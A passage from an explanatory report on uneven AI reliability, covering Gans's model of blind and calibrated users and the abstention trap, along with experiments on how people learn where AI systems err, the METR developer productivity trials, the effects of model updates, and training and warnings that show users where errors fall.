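At *R* = 0.75, the average error is a third larger than the user can tolerate. Blind use is worth 1 − 1/0.75, or about −0.33 per task, so a blind user should refuse the system. The calibrated user gives the AI about half of the tasks and gains an average of 0.53 on each, or about +0.26 averaged over all tasks. Using the AI on the other half would have lost an average of 1.19 per task, because long gaps produce some very large errors.

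Nobody knows σ² perfectly, so Gans suggests treating a real confidence signal as a noisy reading of it. As the signal becomes more precise, the user's results go from little better than the blind user's to almost as good as the calibrated user's.

The same knowledge helps a user decide when to use a chatbot's slower "reasoning" mode, which Gans represents as an extra, imperfect estimate of the answer. Suppose a user can tolerate an error variance of 1, the slow mode costs 0.2 per task, and its extra estimate has an error variance of 1. They should use the fast mode where σ² is below about 0.56, the slow mode between 0.56 and 4, and no AI above 4. A user who cannot see σ² would have to choose one mode for every task.

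### When better models and better information replace each other

If a developer doubles the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 meters. Both averages halve, the engineer's to 2.5 meters and the walker's to 3.4, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on long spans. In the model, more coverage lowers the error everywhere but leaves its relative unevenness unchanged. Gans offers this as one reason benchmark scores can rise while users still meet surprising failures.

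But unevenness does less harm as errors shrink. Under the paper's formulas, the share of tasks on which the AI does more harm than good falls from 38% at *R* = 1 to 12% at *R* = 2 and about 1% at *R* = 4. Failures stay common only if people respond to a better system by trusting it with work where mistakes are more serious, which lowers *q* and brings *R* back down.

Below the threshold, improving the model makes information about its failures more valuable, so the two are complements. If *R* rises from 0.25 to 0.75, a blind user gains nothing, because they should still refuse the system, while a calibrated user's gain rises from 0.09 to 0.26. Past the threshold, improving the model makes that information less valuable, so the two are partial substitutes. If *R* rises from 1 to 2, a blind user's gain rises by 0.50 and a calibrated user's by only 0.21, because the calibrated user was already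 avoiding many of the tasks that the improvement fixed.

A calibrated user gains more than a blind user who makes the best available choice, by 0.09 at *R* = 0.25, 0.34 at *R* = 1 and 0.05 at *R* = 2. Knowing where the system fails helps most when the system is just about good enough to use for everything. Gans reaches the same conclusion about companies that require employees to check AI output. For someone who must use the AI, however, the gain from this knowledge keeps growing as the system gets worse.

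Developers can also reduce error by filling the largest gaps. On a 10-meter stretch of the bridge, a new pylon in the middle of the 8-meter span cuts the walker's average from 6.8 meters to 3.6. A new pylon in the middle of the 2-meter span cuts it only to 6.6. Both bring the engineer's average down to 3.3, so a developer who is judged on that figure has no reason to prefer the more useful repair. In general, the mean error variance that users meet is

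(1 + CV²) / (6λ)

where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their average. For randomly scattered points CV is 1, and for evenly spaced ones it is 0, so even spacing would halve the error without any additional points. It matters most when large errors do disproportionate harm. Gans adds a penalty for large errors to the model and shows that a user with high stakes can be right to choose a system with a worse average if its worst failures are milder.

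### Learning the map by use

Someone without a confidence signal can still learn from experience which tasks are safe. Gans treats this as learning a map that gives the system's error at every possible task. The user checks the AI's answer on a task and gets a noisy reading of the error there. They also believe that similar tasks have similar reliability, so each check tells them something about the neighboring tasks. (Formally, their beliefs are a Gaussian process, a standard tool for estimating an unknown function from scattered readings.)

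Let *m*ₜ be the variance of the user's belief about the task they are least sure of after *t* checks. If it is large, there is still some kind of task on which they can't tell whether the AI is safe. Gans considers a very diligent learner who always tests the task they are least sure of, and shows that

*m*ₜ ≤ 4σₙ²γₜ / (*t* − *t*₀)

Here σₙ² is the variance of the noise in a single check, *t*₀ is the number of checks it takes for *m*ₜ to fall to the level of that noise, and γₜ is the most information that any *t* checks could give about the map. If a few checks reveal nearly everything, γₜ soon almost stops growing and the bound falls quickly as *t* rises, but the bound falls slowly if every part of the map can differ unpredictably from the rest, because γₜ then keeps growing.

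γₜ grows quickly when the number of dimensions *d* is large, meaning that tasks can differ in many independent ways, such as topic, length, language or whether they include a picture. γₜ also grows quickly when the map is rough, meaning that reliability changes sharply between neighboring tasks, because a check on one task then reveals little about the others. For one standard family of maps, γₜ grows roughly like *t* raised to the power *d*/(2ν + *d*), where ν measures how smooth the map is. Ignoring some slower-growing factors, halving the bound takes 2 raised to the power 1 + *d*/(2ν) times as many checks.

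For a rough map with ν = 1/2, that is 4 times as many checks in one dimension, 64 times as many in five and 2,048 times as many in ten. For a smoother map with ν = 5/2, it is only 8 times as many in ten dimensions. This fits the common experience that people soon learn what to expect from a chatbot they use for one repetitive job, but keep being surprised by one they ask about everything.

Gans calls the result "a speed limit on mastery", but the inequality is an upper bound on the user's uncertainty after *t* checks. It guarantees that a diligent tester will learn at least a certain amount, and doesn't rule out faster learning. The claim that learning is slow when there are many dimensions is plausible, but proving it would require a lower bound on uncertainty.

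Unlike non-experts, the learner in the model can also risk testing the AI on dangerous tasks and can tell, at least roughly, how wrong each answer was. A tenant who can't judge legal advice would have to pay a lawyer to check each answer or rely on hints so vague that σₙ² would be very large.

### The abstention trap

Most people don't test an AI where they expect it to fail. In a second version of the learning model, the user gives the AI a task only if the AI's estimated error on it, plus a margin for doubt, is at most *q*. The user sees results only for those tasks, so their beliefs about all other tasks don't change.

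Now suppose the developer releases a better version that makes some unsafe tasks safe. The user still avoids those tasks and never finds out. Gans assumes that the user learns nothing from a check about tasks beyond a certain distance from the task checked. He then proves that improvements beyond that distance from everything the user has tried make no difference to them until they try something there. He calls this the abstention trap. Someone who gave up showing clocks to chatbots in 2025 would not learn from their own use how much newer models have improved at reading them.

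An improvement close to what the user already does can lead them to use the AI for more tasks. Suppose the AI's error on a familiar task is 0.4 lower than the user had estimated. If the user considers a result on that task half as informative about a neighboring task as a direct check, and their doubt is as large as the noise in a check, they will lower their estimate of the neighboring task's error by 0.1 on average. That may be enough to make the neighboring task look safe, and trying it can then make another task look safe too. Gans suggests that developers should release new versions with clear evidence of what has improved, or with confidence signals that spare people the need to explore.

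The trap depends on the assumption that a new version is never worse at anything. Gans makes that assumption to show that people can miss improvements even when trying them would be safe. If an update can damage old skills, as further training did in Tsiokos's small networks, caution about a new version is sensible.

The model has no equivalent trap for people who rely on an AI too much. Every task they give the AI produces some evidence of how wrong its answer was, so they tend to correct a mistaken belief that a task is safe. In practice, non-experts often get no such evidence because they can't see that the answer was wrong.

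### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Real tasks differ in more ways than a line can represent. Gans replies that the inspection paradox also holds in several dimensions, because each known point has a region of tasks around it and a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a large region than in a small one. He accepts that the exact formulas don't carry over. A line may also make progress look easier than it is, because halving every distance between known points takes twice as many points on a line but about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions.

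The assumption that known points are scattered at random matters little, because the formula with CV works for almost any pattern of gaps. The assumption that they are equally dense everywhere is harder to defend, because language models do better on tasks that are common in their training text, and probably on work that a computer can check. Gans mentions varying density as an extension. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) starts from that idea and argues that unevenness arises because training concentrates a limited amount of adjustment on some abilities at the expense of others. The paper leaves testing this theory on real systems to future work. If the theory is right, users are somewhat better off than in Gans's model, because they could partly guess where the gaps are.

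Gans's system makes the best possible use of what it knows, so it errs only where knowledge is missing. Real systems also fail to use knowledge they have, as Wu and colleagues found. The learning results still hold despite this, because Gans lets the map of errors take any shape in that part of the paper. The rule that a blind user should compare the average error with what they can tolerate also holds, but the threshold in terms of λ and the figure of +0.26 do not. Both also assume that answers can be slightly wrong, which is impossible when the choice is between "walk" and "drive".

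The model also assumes that a user's tasks are spread evenly along the line. If they aren't, the result can reverse. If the walker spent 80% of the time on the short spans, the average span underfoot would be 3.2 meters, and the engineer's 5 would be too pessimistic. People may well ask mostly common questions, which are the ones AI systems handle best. Gans (2026) drops the assumption in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. In that model, a system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when the tasks an organization uses it for most are those it handles worst. Gans recommends that developers publish scores for each category of task, so that users can weight them by their own needs.

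Stakes also vary, but the model gives each user a single *q*. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues had six language models rate 609 tasks from 27 computer occupations, and human experts checked some of the ratings. Across occupations, the average risk of using AI ranged from 1.50 to 4.16 on a scale of 0 to 5, a wider spread than for productivity gains. Most conversations with Claude that matched one of these tasks involved high gains and medium risk, and few involved high risk. This suggests that people bring some kinds of tasks to AI more often than others, although the evidence covers only skilled occupations and rests mostly on ratings by language models.

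Gans assumes that people's alternative to using the AI has the same value on every task, though in practice that value also varies. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model that cites his work, treats human abilities as uneven too, in ways that differ from person to person. In that model, a team of people with complementary strengths can outperform a more capable AI.

Gans's paper dates from January 2026, and nobody seems to have tested its model against data. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) instead simulates people who repeatedly choose between working alone, accepting the AI's answer unchecked, and using the AI but verifying its answer. Each outcome changes their beliefs about the AI, and in one version they are also more likely to accept unchecked answers if people around them do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that society's capacity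 to verify AI output will limit how much value people get from it, however capable the systems become.

In Gans's model, all users reason perfectly from what they see. But in the experiments of *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people adjusted their beliefs about the AI too little after seeing results. They relied on those beliefs, as well as the AI's actual accuracy, when deciding what to delegate.

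## Whether people learn the frontier from experience

Outside Gans's model, people can learn where a system fails only under three conditions. They need outcome feedback, meaning they find out afterwards whether an answer was right. The errors have to correlate with a feature users can notice beforehand, such as the subject of a question or the presence of a photo. And the system has to stay the same long enough for what they learned to still apply. Laboratory experiments can meet all three conditions, and people in them do learn where a system fails. Most everyday use of chatbots doesn't meet at least one of them.

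### When errors follow a rule that people can see

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a game to study how people learn a system's error boundary, the conditions under which it makes mistakes. Objects move along an assembly line, and the player judges whether each one is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer, which the player can accept, or the player can press a "compute" button that gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one loses 16, so accepting makes money on average only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

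The researchers randomly generated the rule for which objects were defective, so players could not judge the objects themselves. In that sense the players were all non-experts, and they could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin. They saw the result after each choice.

In one player's game, Marvin erred whenever the object was a small circle. The player lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. Then they lost money on small blue circles and learned to override Marvin on those too. After one more loss on a small red circle, they seem to have realized that color didn't matter, and they played perfectly from then on. They made far more mistakes before round 45 than after it, even though the rule involved only two of the objects' three features.

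A rule gets harder to find as objects gain features. If an object has three features with two possible values each, there are 12 possible rules of the form "small and circle". With ten features there are 180. In the experiments, players' scores generally fell as the researchers added features. Scores were also lower when Marvin erred on two kinds of object (for example, red squares and small circles) than when it erred on one. For a given number of features, scores rose when the rule involved more of those features. Bansal and colleagues attributed this to the errors being more specific.

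They also tested versions in which the rule predicted Marvin's errors less reliably. In some, Marvin was right on every object the rule didn't cover but wrong on only 85% or 70% of those it did. The share of players who made the best choice still rose over time and reached 100%. In another version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects the rule covered and 15% of the others, and the share stayed close to 50%, with almost no improvement.

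Those scattered errors made the rule harder to find and less valuable. Accepting Marvin's answer outside the rule now earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4. Players who had found the rule would still lose 16 cents on about one in seven of the objects they accepted, and could easily take those losses as evidence that they had the wrong rule.

Each version of the game had only 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some players who were trying but never worked out the rule, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

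A few chatbot failures resemble Marvin's. Someone who asks image generators for clocks will soon notice that the hands are at ten past ten, and could learn to supply a drawing of the right time. But most failures are more like the version of the game that players couldn't learn. For example, GPT-5.4 was right about half the time on questions where some object had to be at the destination, and it also made errors on other kinds of questions. A user who asked a few of the questions about objects would see some right answers and some wrong ones.

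Users also have to work out which of far more than ten features matter. Some that matter are invisible to them, such as the instructions a company places before their question. Bansal and colleagues call this a representation mismatch. Two cases that differ for the system look the same to the person, who can't see why it succeeds on one and fails on the other. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), researchers have still done little to compare how different error patterns affect people who work with AI.

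### Judging a system without learning whether it was right

Marvin's players learned the result every time. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied how people judge a model without that feedback. Their 301 participants, recruited online, read about real speed dates and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They made a first guess, saw a program's prediction, and then gave a final answer. Nobody told them whether they or the program had been right.

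The first 20 dates were ones people tend to feel sure about. In a pilot study, the majority's confident answer was right on 14 of them. Lu and Yin used these results to build three programs that each got exactly 14 of the 20 right but agreed with the majority on 100%, 70% or 40% of them. The three programs gave identical answers for the last ten dates, which were harder to predict.

Participants relied more on a program that had agreed with them more often, whether its prediction was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the program, the 100% agreement group switched to its answer more often than the 40% group, by about half a standard deviation. Participants also considered a program that had agreed with them more often to be more accurate, competent and reliable.

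The program that always agreed with the majority was wrong on the same six dates as the majority, so it could never have corrected a typical participant. The program that agreed least was right on all six, and people trusted it least. It made six errors of its own, on dates that most people got right, so following it blindly would have been no better. But a program is more useful as a second opinion when its mistakes differ from the user's.

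People who know a subject can reasonably judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. Suppose someone answers two-option questions with 90% accuracy, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They will agree with an AI that is right 90% of the time on 82% of questions, but with one that is right 60% of the time on only 58%. Someone who is guessing will agree with either AI half the time, so agreement gives them no information about its quality, though it may seem to if they are confident in their guesses.

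In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants before the last ten dates that the program had been right on either 50% or 80% of the first 20. Participants then relied on the program more if they had been told the higher figure, and the amount of agreement no longer made a significant difference. This one figure replaced the impression people had formed over 20 dates, but gave them no way to identify which of the next ten predictions to doubt.

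### Learning the average and learning where the errors are

People can quickly learn how good a chatbot is overall if someone tells them the right answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people answer 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability, facts and logic. A group of 90 students who tried the questions beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right for some people, right half the time for some, and always wrong for others. The fifth conversation measured the effect of this record.

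When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, those whose assistant had been helpful followed it 67% of the time, compared with 21% for those whose assistant had been unhelpful. Without that feedback, people followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48% of the time, which Jones and colleagues treat as equally persuasive. Trust tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, rather than building slowly as the assistant proved reliable.

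Talking to the model was a poor way to learn the answer. The model was generally about as persuasive when it argued for a false answer as for a true one. Arguments for the true answer were more persuasive only among people who were already very confident in their own answer, who least need the help.

The participants learned whether their assistant was usually right or usually wrong. They couldn't have learned more, because its errors didn't depend on the kind of question. A good record helped a short message stating the assistant's answer about as much as it helped a full discussion, which also suggests that people were learning how far to trust a source and little else. A real chatbot is right on most questions, so someone who learned only its average accuracy would trust it on all of them.

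*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) comes closer to testing whether people distinguish good advice from bad. Non-experts did an art task with an AI that was right on 19 trials and misleading on five. On those five, their accuracy dropped from a baseline of 51% to 34%. People who did better on the misleading trials tended to do worse on the other 19, with a correlation of about −0.42. This would be expected if some people listened to the AI less on every trial, and so avoided more bad advice and missed more good advice without being better at telling them apart.

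In a similar test with dermatology professionals, misleading advice lowered their accuracy by 7 percentage points instead of 17. But when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only about 10% of the time, compared with about 31% in the art group. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but much of the professionals' protection seems to have come from keeping their own answers, which for a non-expert would usually be guesses.

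### Why the outcome often never arrives

Lu and Yin mention several reasons why people may not find out how well a system has done. The outcome can take years to appear, as with a long-term investment. The decision can also prevent anyone from observing the outcome. For example, a college that rejects an applicant never learns how that student would have done there.

In everyday questions, non-experts may find out about only some of a chatbot's mistakes. A tenant who is wrongly told they can get their deposit back will write to the landlord and may soon hear why they have no claim, but a tenant who is wrongly told they can't will drop the matter and never learn of the error. Over many such questions, people might get a fair idea of how far to trust the chatbot when it says they have a claim, but they would not learn how often it wrongly says they don't.

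Even when people see the result of following AI advice, they can misjudge the advice. Most minor illnesses clear up whatever the patient does, so useless advice about a cough will usually seem to have worked. A Kenyan shopkeeper who cut her prices on an AI's advice and then had a bad month couldn't tell whether the advice was to blame or her customers were short of money.

Some AI mistakes become apparent only when they cause a disaster. The Straits Times column *How can we tell good AI from bad?* says the worst cases are those where it is hard to know whether the AI has done well and failure has serious consequences, such as engineering calculations that seem fine until the first storm. The column adds that these cases become more common as AI improves, because harder tasks are often harder to evaluate.

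Rare errors are hard to learn about from experience, even with perfect feedback. Suppose a system gets one in fifty questions of some kind wrong, and a person asks one such question a week and always finds out the right answer. They have about a 35% chance of seeing no mistakes in a year. If they find out the right answer only one time in ten, the chance is about 90%. Someone who learns the right answers to five questions of a kind that the system gets right 45% of the time will almost certainly see an error. Experience can therefore warn people away from the kinds of question that a system often gets wrong, if they learn the outcomes. It is much worse at showing them the difference between 98% and 99.9% accuracy, which may be the difference that matters for a drug dose.

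### Feeling faster and being slower

Software developers get better feedback than most people, because code often fails visibly and colleagues review it, but they can still misjudge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the research organization METR with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models of the time.

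Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but a developer who believed in the 20% saving would have put the time without AI at about 149 minutes.

The developers could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their time forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without), and they were wrong only about the effect of the AI.

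The developers were also free to work without AI on tasks where it was allowed, so anyone who could tell that it would slow them down could have avoided the delay. In the screen recordings, they used it on about 84% of those tasks. Some said that the experiment had led them to use it more than usual, but those developers slowed down about as much as the others. Becker and colleagues found no clear sign of improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor.

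One reason may be that developers don't do the same task both with and without AI, so they have to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Each did only about 15 tasks, which ranged from minutes to hours, and a 19% slowdown would be hard to notice amid that variation. Even with all 246 tasks and random assignment, the plausible range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. Some developers also found working with AI easier, which may have made it feel faster. In the recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output or doing nothing.

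The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both ranges of plausible values include no effect, though (from 38% less to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the real gains are probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. People who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long a single task took.

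The follow-up therefore changes what is known about how much AI helps developers, but it includes no new comparison of their perceived and actual speed. The evidence for a gap between the two still comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools. METR continues to treat developers' own estimates of their gains as unreliable.

Reluctance to work without AI also limits what developers can learn. In Gans's abstention trap, people who avoid an AI never discover that it has improved. Developers who use AI for everything have a similar problem, because they stop finding out how they would do without it. This does them little harm if the AI is helping, but they can no longer tell whether it is.

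Non-experts are less able to make this comparison, since they often don't know how long a job would take by hand or how well they would do it. They may also benefit more from AI. In the 2025 trial, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best, so the size and direction of the error could easily differ for someone new to the work.

### When the system changes

When a developer updates an AI system, what people have learned about it can suddenly become wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), from the same group as the Marvin experiments, tested this by having people work with an AI for 150 rounds. After 75 rounds, when people had learned where the AI erred, the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. People's results improved when the new version made errors only where the old one had. When it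 erred in new places, their results got worse after the switch and then settled again, even though the new version was more accurate.

The effect can be large under Marvin's payoffs. Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 objects, and the player knows which 20 it gets wrong. They accept the 80 right answers and earn 320 cents. An update then raises accuracy to 85 of 100, but all 15 errors are on objects where the player trusts Marvin. If the player doesn't change their habits, they accept 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earn 20 cents. They also still check the other 20 objects, though the new version is always right on them.

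Raising accuracy much further wouldn't fully solve this. If the new version is right on 98 objects and its two errors fall among the trusted ones, the player earns 280 cents, still less than before. Until people change what they use a system for, an update can affect them only through the tasks they already give it. In this example the old version made no errors on those tasks, so an update could only add some. Chatbots do make mistakes on questions that people trust them with, and a good update will correct many of these, so users may well be better off from the first day.

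Researchers measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the first example above, this is 65 out of 80, or 81%. The same 2019 work simulated updates with data from three high-stakes fields and found that compatibility could be surprisingly low even when the only change was more training data. It also proposed a retraining method that penalizes new errors and lets developers give up some accuracy for more compatibility.

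No one seems to have published an experiment that follows chatbot users through a real update, so it isn't clear how often updates hurt people in this way. The closest recent evidence comes from one part of *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, in which the researchers lowered the quality of an AI's help partway through. The rate at which people made the advantageous move dropped sharply and then only partly recovered.

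Chatbot users also have a harder time telling when the system has changed than the players in 2019 did. A company can change an app's answers by editing its hidden instructions, without releasing a new model, just as the interview-coaching prompts changed answers to the car-wash question. A user who notices more mistakes than usual has to work out whether the system has changed, their questions have become harder, or they have been unlucky. Players in the game could tell within a few dozen rounds because they learned every result.

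### Which frontiers a non-expert could learn

Non-experts have the best chance of learning where AI is reliable when tasks are small, frequent, and clearly succeed or fail. Someone who asks a chatbot how to change a setting on their phone couldn't have judged the answer in advance, but will know within a minute whether the menu it describes exists. If they ask such questions every week, they can learn that the chatbot gives good answers about one phone and useless ones about another, and each mistake wastes little time. Updates will make some of this knowledge outdated, but a person who keeps seeing results can replace it.

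Testing AI output teaches people where it is reliable only if the test can reveal mistakes. A user learns something from a spreadsheet formula that produces an error message, but not from one that produces a plausible wrong total, unless they work out a few rows by hand. Similarly, code can run perfectly and still contain a security hole.

People can learn some weak spots from very few outcomes because the questions that trigger them share an easily noticed feature. Someone who discovers that a chatbot was out of date about the newest iPhone can reasonably become suspicious whenever they ask for the newest anything, because the word "newest" is easy to spot and there is an obvious reason why it matters. Few weaknesses are this easy to recognize, and people can also pick the wrong feature, as the player who thought that Marvin had trouble with small red circles did.

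Experience is least useful for the occasional serious question about health, law or money. The results come late or not at all, and luck affects them. Whether the AI is reliable may depend on a detail that the person doesn't know to mention. A tenant might need advice about a deposit once every few years, and by then the chatbot that advised them last time will probably have been replaced, so remembering how well it did would be of little use.

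Expectations formed on one kind of task can carry over to others. Someone who has had months of good answers about phones and spreadsheets may be more inclined to believe a chatbot about a drug interaction, even though they have never found out whether its medical answers were right.

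## Training and warnings that show users where errors fall

If non-experts rarely learn from experience where an AI is reliable, someone who has tested the system could tell them. The tester could teach people beforehand which kinds of question the AI gets wrong, or attach warnings to particular answers during use. Either is more specific than the general prompting overview that BCG's consultants received.

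A good warning makes people rely less on wrong answers and just as much on right ones. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a person accepts 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, so 72 right and 18 wrong. If told only that AI makes mistakes, they might accept half of each, or 40 right and 10 wrong, giving up 32 right answers to avoid 8 wrong ones. A warning that showed where the errors were could lead them to reject many of the 18 wrong answers and still accept almost all of the 72 right ones.

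### Lessons from chosen examples

People may judge a new case by recalling similar ones. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) builds a training method on this idea. The method starts with questions whose answers are known and works out whether the person or the AI is more likely to get each one right. A program then picks teaching examples one at a time, always adding the one that would most improve the results of someone who applied its lesson to all similar questions.

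The learner first answers the example or leaves it to the AI. They then see the right answer, the AI's answer, and which choice would have been better. Next they see two similar questions that call for opposite choices, along with words typical of the group. Finally, they write a rule in their own words, such as "The AI is good at questions about soccer."

The researchers tested this with 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages with help from a simulated AI, which was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 had nine lessons and then answered 15 new questions with their rules still on the screen. Another 50 had no lessons but, unlike the taught group, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions.

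The two groups scored almost the same, 58.2 and 57.6 out of 100. The study's averages show roughly which questions people left to the AI.

| | Left to the AI when it was right (of 7) | Left to the AI when it was wrong (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons, AI's answer visible | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Lessons, AI's answer hidden | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Lessons, and wrote the right rules | 4.3 | 3.7 |

The lessons did not reduce the number of questions people left to the AI when it was wrong. The comparison puts the lessons at a disadvantage, because the untaught group could reject an answer that looked wrong. But the taught group did better on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 versus 57.6), so the lessons may have helped them see which questions they could handle.

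Only 25 of the 50 taught participants wrote the right rules. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as saying the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at questions about musicians. Those who got the rules right scored about nine points higher than the rest, though they may also have been more careful. Even they relied on the AI for nearly half of the topics it was bad at. Real systems' errors don't follow topics this neatly, so lessons about them would probably be harder to learn.

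### Rules that a program writes

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to write the rules instead of depending on people to find them. The researchers first recorded how well people did without the AI and when they chose to use it. The program places similar questions or pictures close together and searches for neighborhoods where people's usual choice makes them less accurate, for example because they ignore an AI that does better than they do. It rejects neighborhoods that are too small or too large, or in which the best choice varies too much.

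A language model then describes each neighborhood from examples inside and outside it. The program looks for an outside example that fits the description and an inside example that doesn't, and the language model uses them to revise the description. In one illustration, the first description of a set of road pictures mentions highways at night but not that they are nearly empty. After the program finds a picture of a busy city street at night, the revised description makes the difference clear.

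Users practice on an example from each neighborhood, find out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the rule. At the end they repeat the examples they got wrong.

In the first test, participants judged whether blurred road photos contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition program. Each group had 50 people, who each judged 20 photos per condition. People alone were right 78.5% of the time, and the program alone 79.0%. People with the program but no lessons were right 77.2% of the time, and those with lessons 82.6%. That 5.4-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Because people with lessons also did better than either people or the program alone, they were probably choosing better between their own judgment and the program's.

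The lessons also raised the share of photos on which people pressed the button to accept the program's answer, from 16.5% to 25.5%. The study doesn't report how often they did so when the program was wrong, so the gain in accuracy may have come from accepting more right answers. Another group practiced with feedback but never saw the rules. It scored 80.4%, close enough to the lesson group's 82.6% that the rules may have added little to the practice.

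All participants had also received a card listing the program's accuracy on different kinds of photo. It gave 62% for photos with one to four traffic lights and 86% for photos with none. Someone who needs help to see whether a photo contains a traffic light can't tell which figure applies.

In the second test, participants used GPT-3.5 to help answer questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. People alone got 52.8% right, GPT-3.5 alone got 72.9%, and people with GPT-3.5 but no lessons got 75.0%. People with both GPT-3.5 and lessons got 74.4%, and they accepted GPT-3.5's answer about as often as people without lessons (40.6% of the time, compared with 40.0%).

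Another group had no lessons, but during the test they saw the matching rule and its advice next to a question. They pressed the button less often (34.2%) and got fewer questions right (69.8%). Chance alone could explain this drop in accuracy. But some of the answers they gave up were probably right, because accuracy shouldn't have fallen if the advice had turned people away only from wrong ones.

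### Why lessons about language models are harder

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the MMLU lessons failed. They used two measures to decide whether language models have patterns of failure worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in a group of questions. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones.

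In the errand example from the start of this report, the 100 car-wash questions contain 55 of the system's 100 errors, so their coverage is 55%. Their error ratio is 55 wrong answers to 45 right ones, or about 1.2. The coffee questions contain the other 45 errors, but their error ratio is 45 to 855, or about 0.05, so a warning against them would steer users away from 19 right answers for every wrong one.

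Stringham and colleagues considered a group of problems worth teaching users about if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model is wrong at least one time in three. They applied this threshold to 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill each one required. Five skills met it for GPT-3.5, and together they covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, one skill met it and covered 11.2%. A user who learned this pattern perfectly would still meet almost nine tenths of GPT-4o's errors without a warning. Patterns do exist, but as models improve, there may be less to teach, and the errors that remain are more scattered.

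The researchers then tested whether programs could find these known patterns, rating each program's descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (a perfect match). The 2023 method never averaged more than 3.25, and descriptions rated 3 often left out something important. Giving a language model all the failed questions and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases.

They also replaced accuracy as the measure of the lessons' success, because a person may know that the AI will fail and still have no better answer. Twenty people said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 MMLU questions, then studied the 2023 descriptions and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them got better at predicting where the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large.

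This is the best evidence that people can learn a language model's weak spots from a description, but it has serious limits. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers first tried paid online volunteers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six to have understood the task. Participants also saw the same questions before and after the lessons, and no comparison group saw them twice without lessons. Part of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with the questions.

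The lessons also made some predictions worse. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on general facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but it fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have matched questions in the last two subjects to descriptions that didn't really fit. Using a rule about a subject requires recognizing which questions belong to it, and non-experts will often find that hard.

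People who get better at predicting where an AI will be wrong don't always give better answers. Someone who would otherwise guess may do better using an AI that is often wrong, so a warning helps them only if they can ask someone better informed, look the answer up or postpone the decision. In most of these experiments, participants could do none of these things.

### Warnings next to the affected items

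Users don't have to match questions to rules if the warning appears only where it applies. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such warnings on 225 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, sorted satellite images by what they showed, or identified birds. For each task, one group worked alone, one used an AI, and one used the same AI with warnings.

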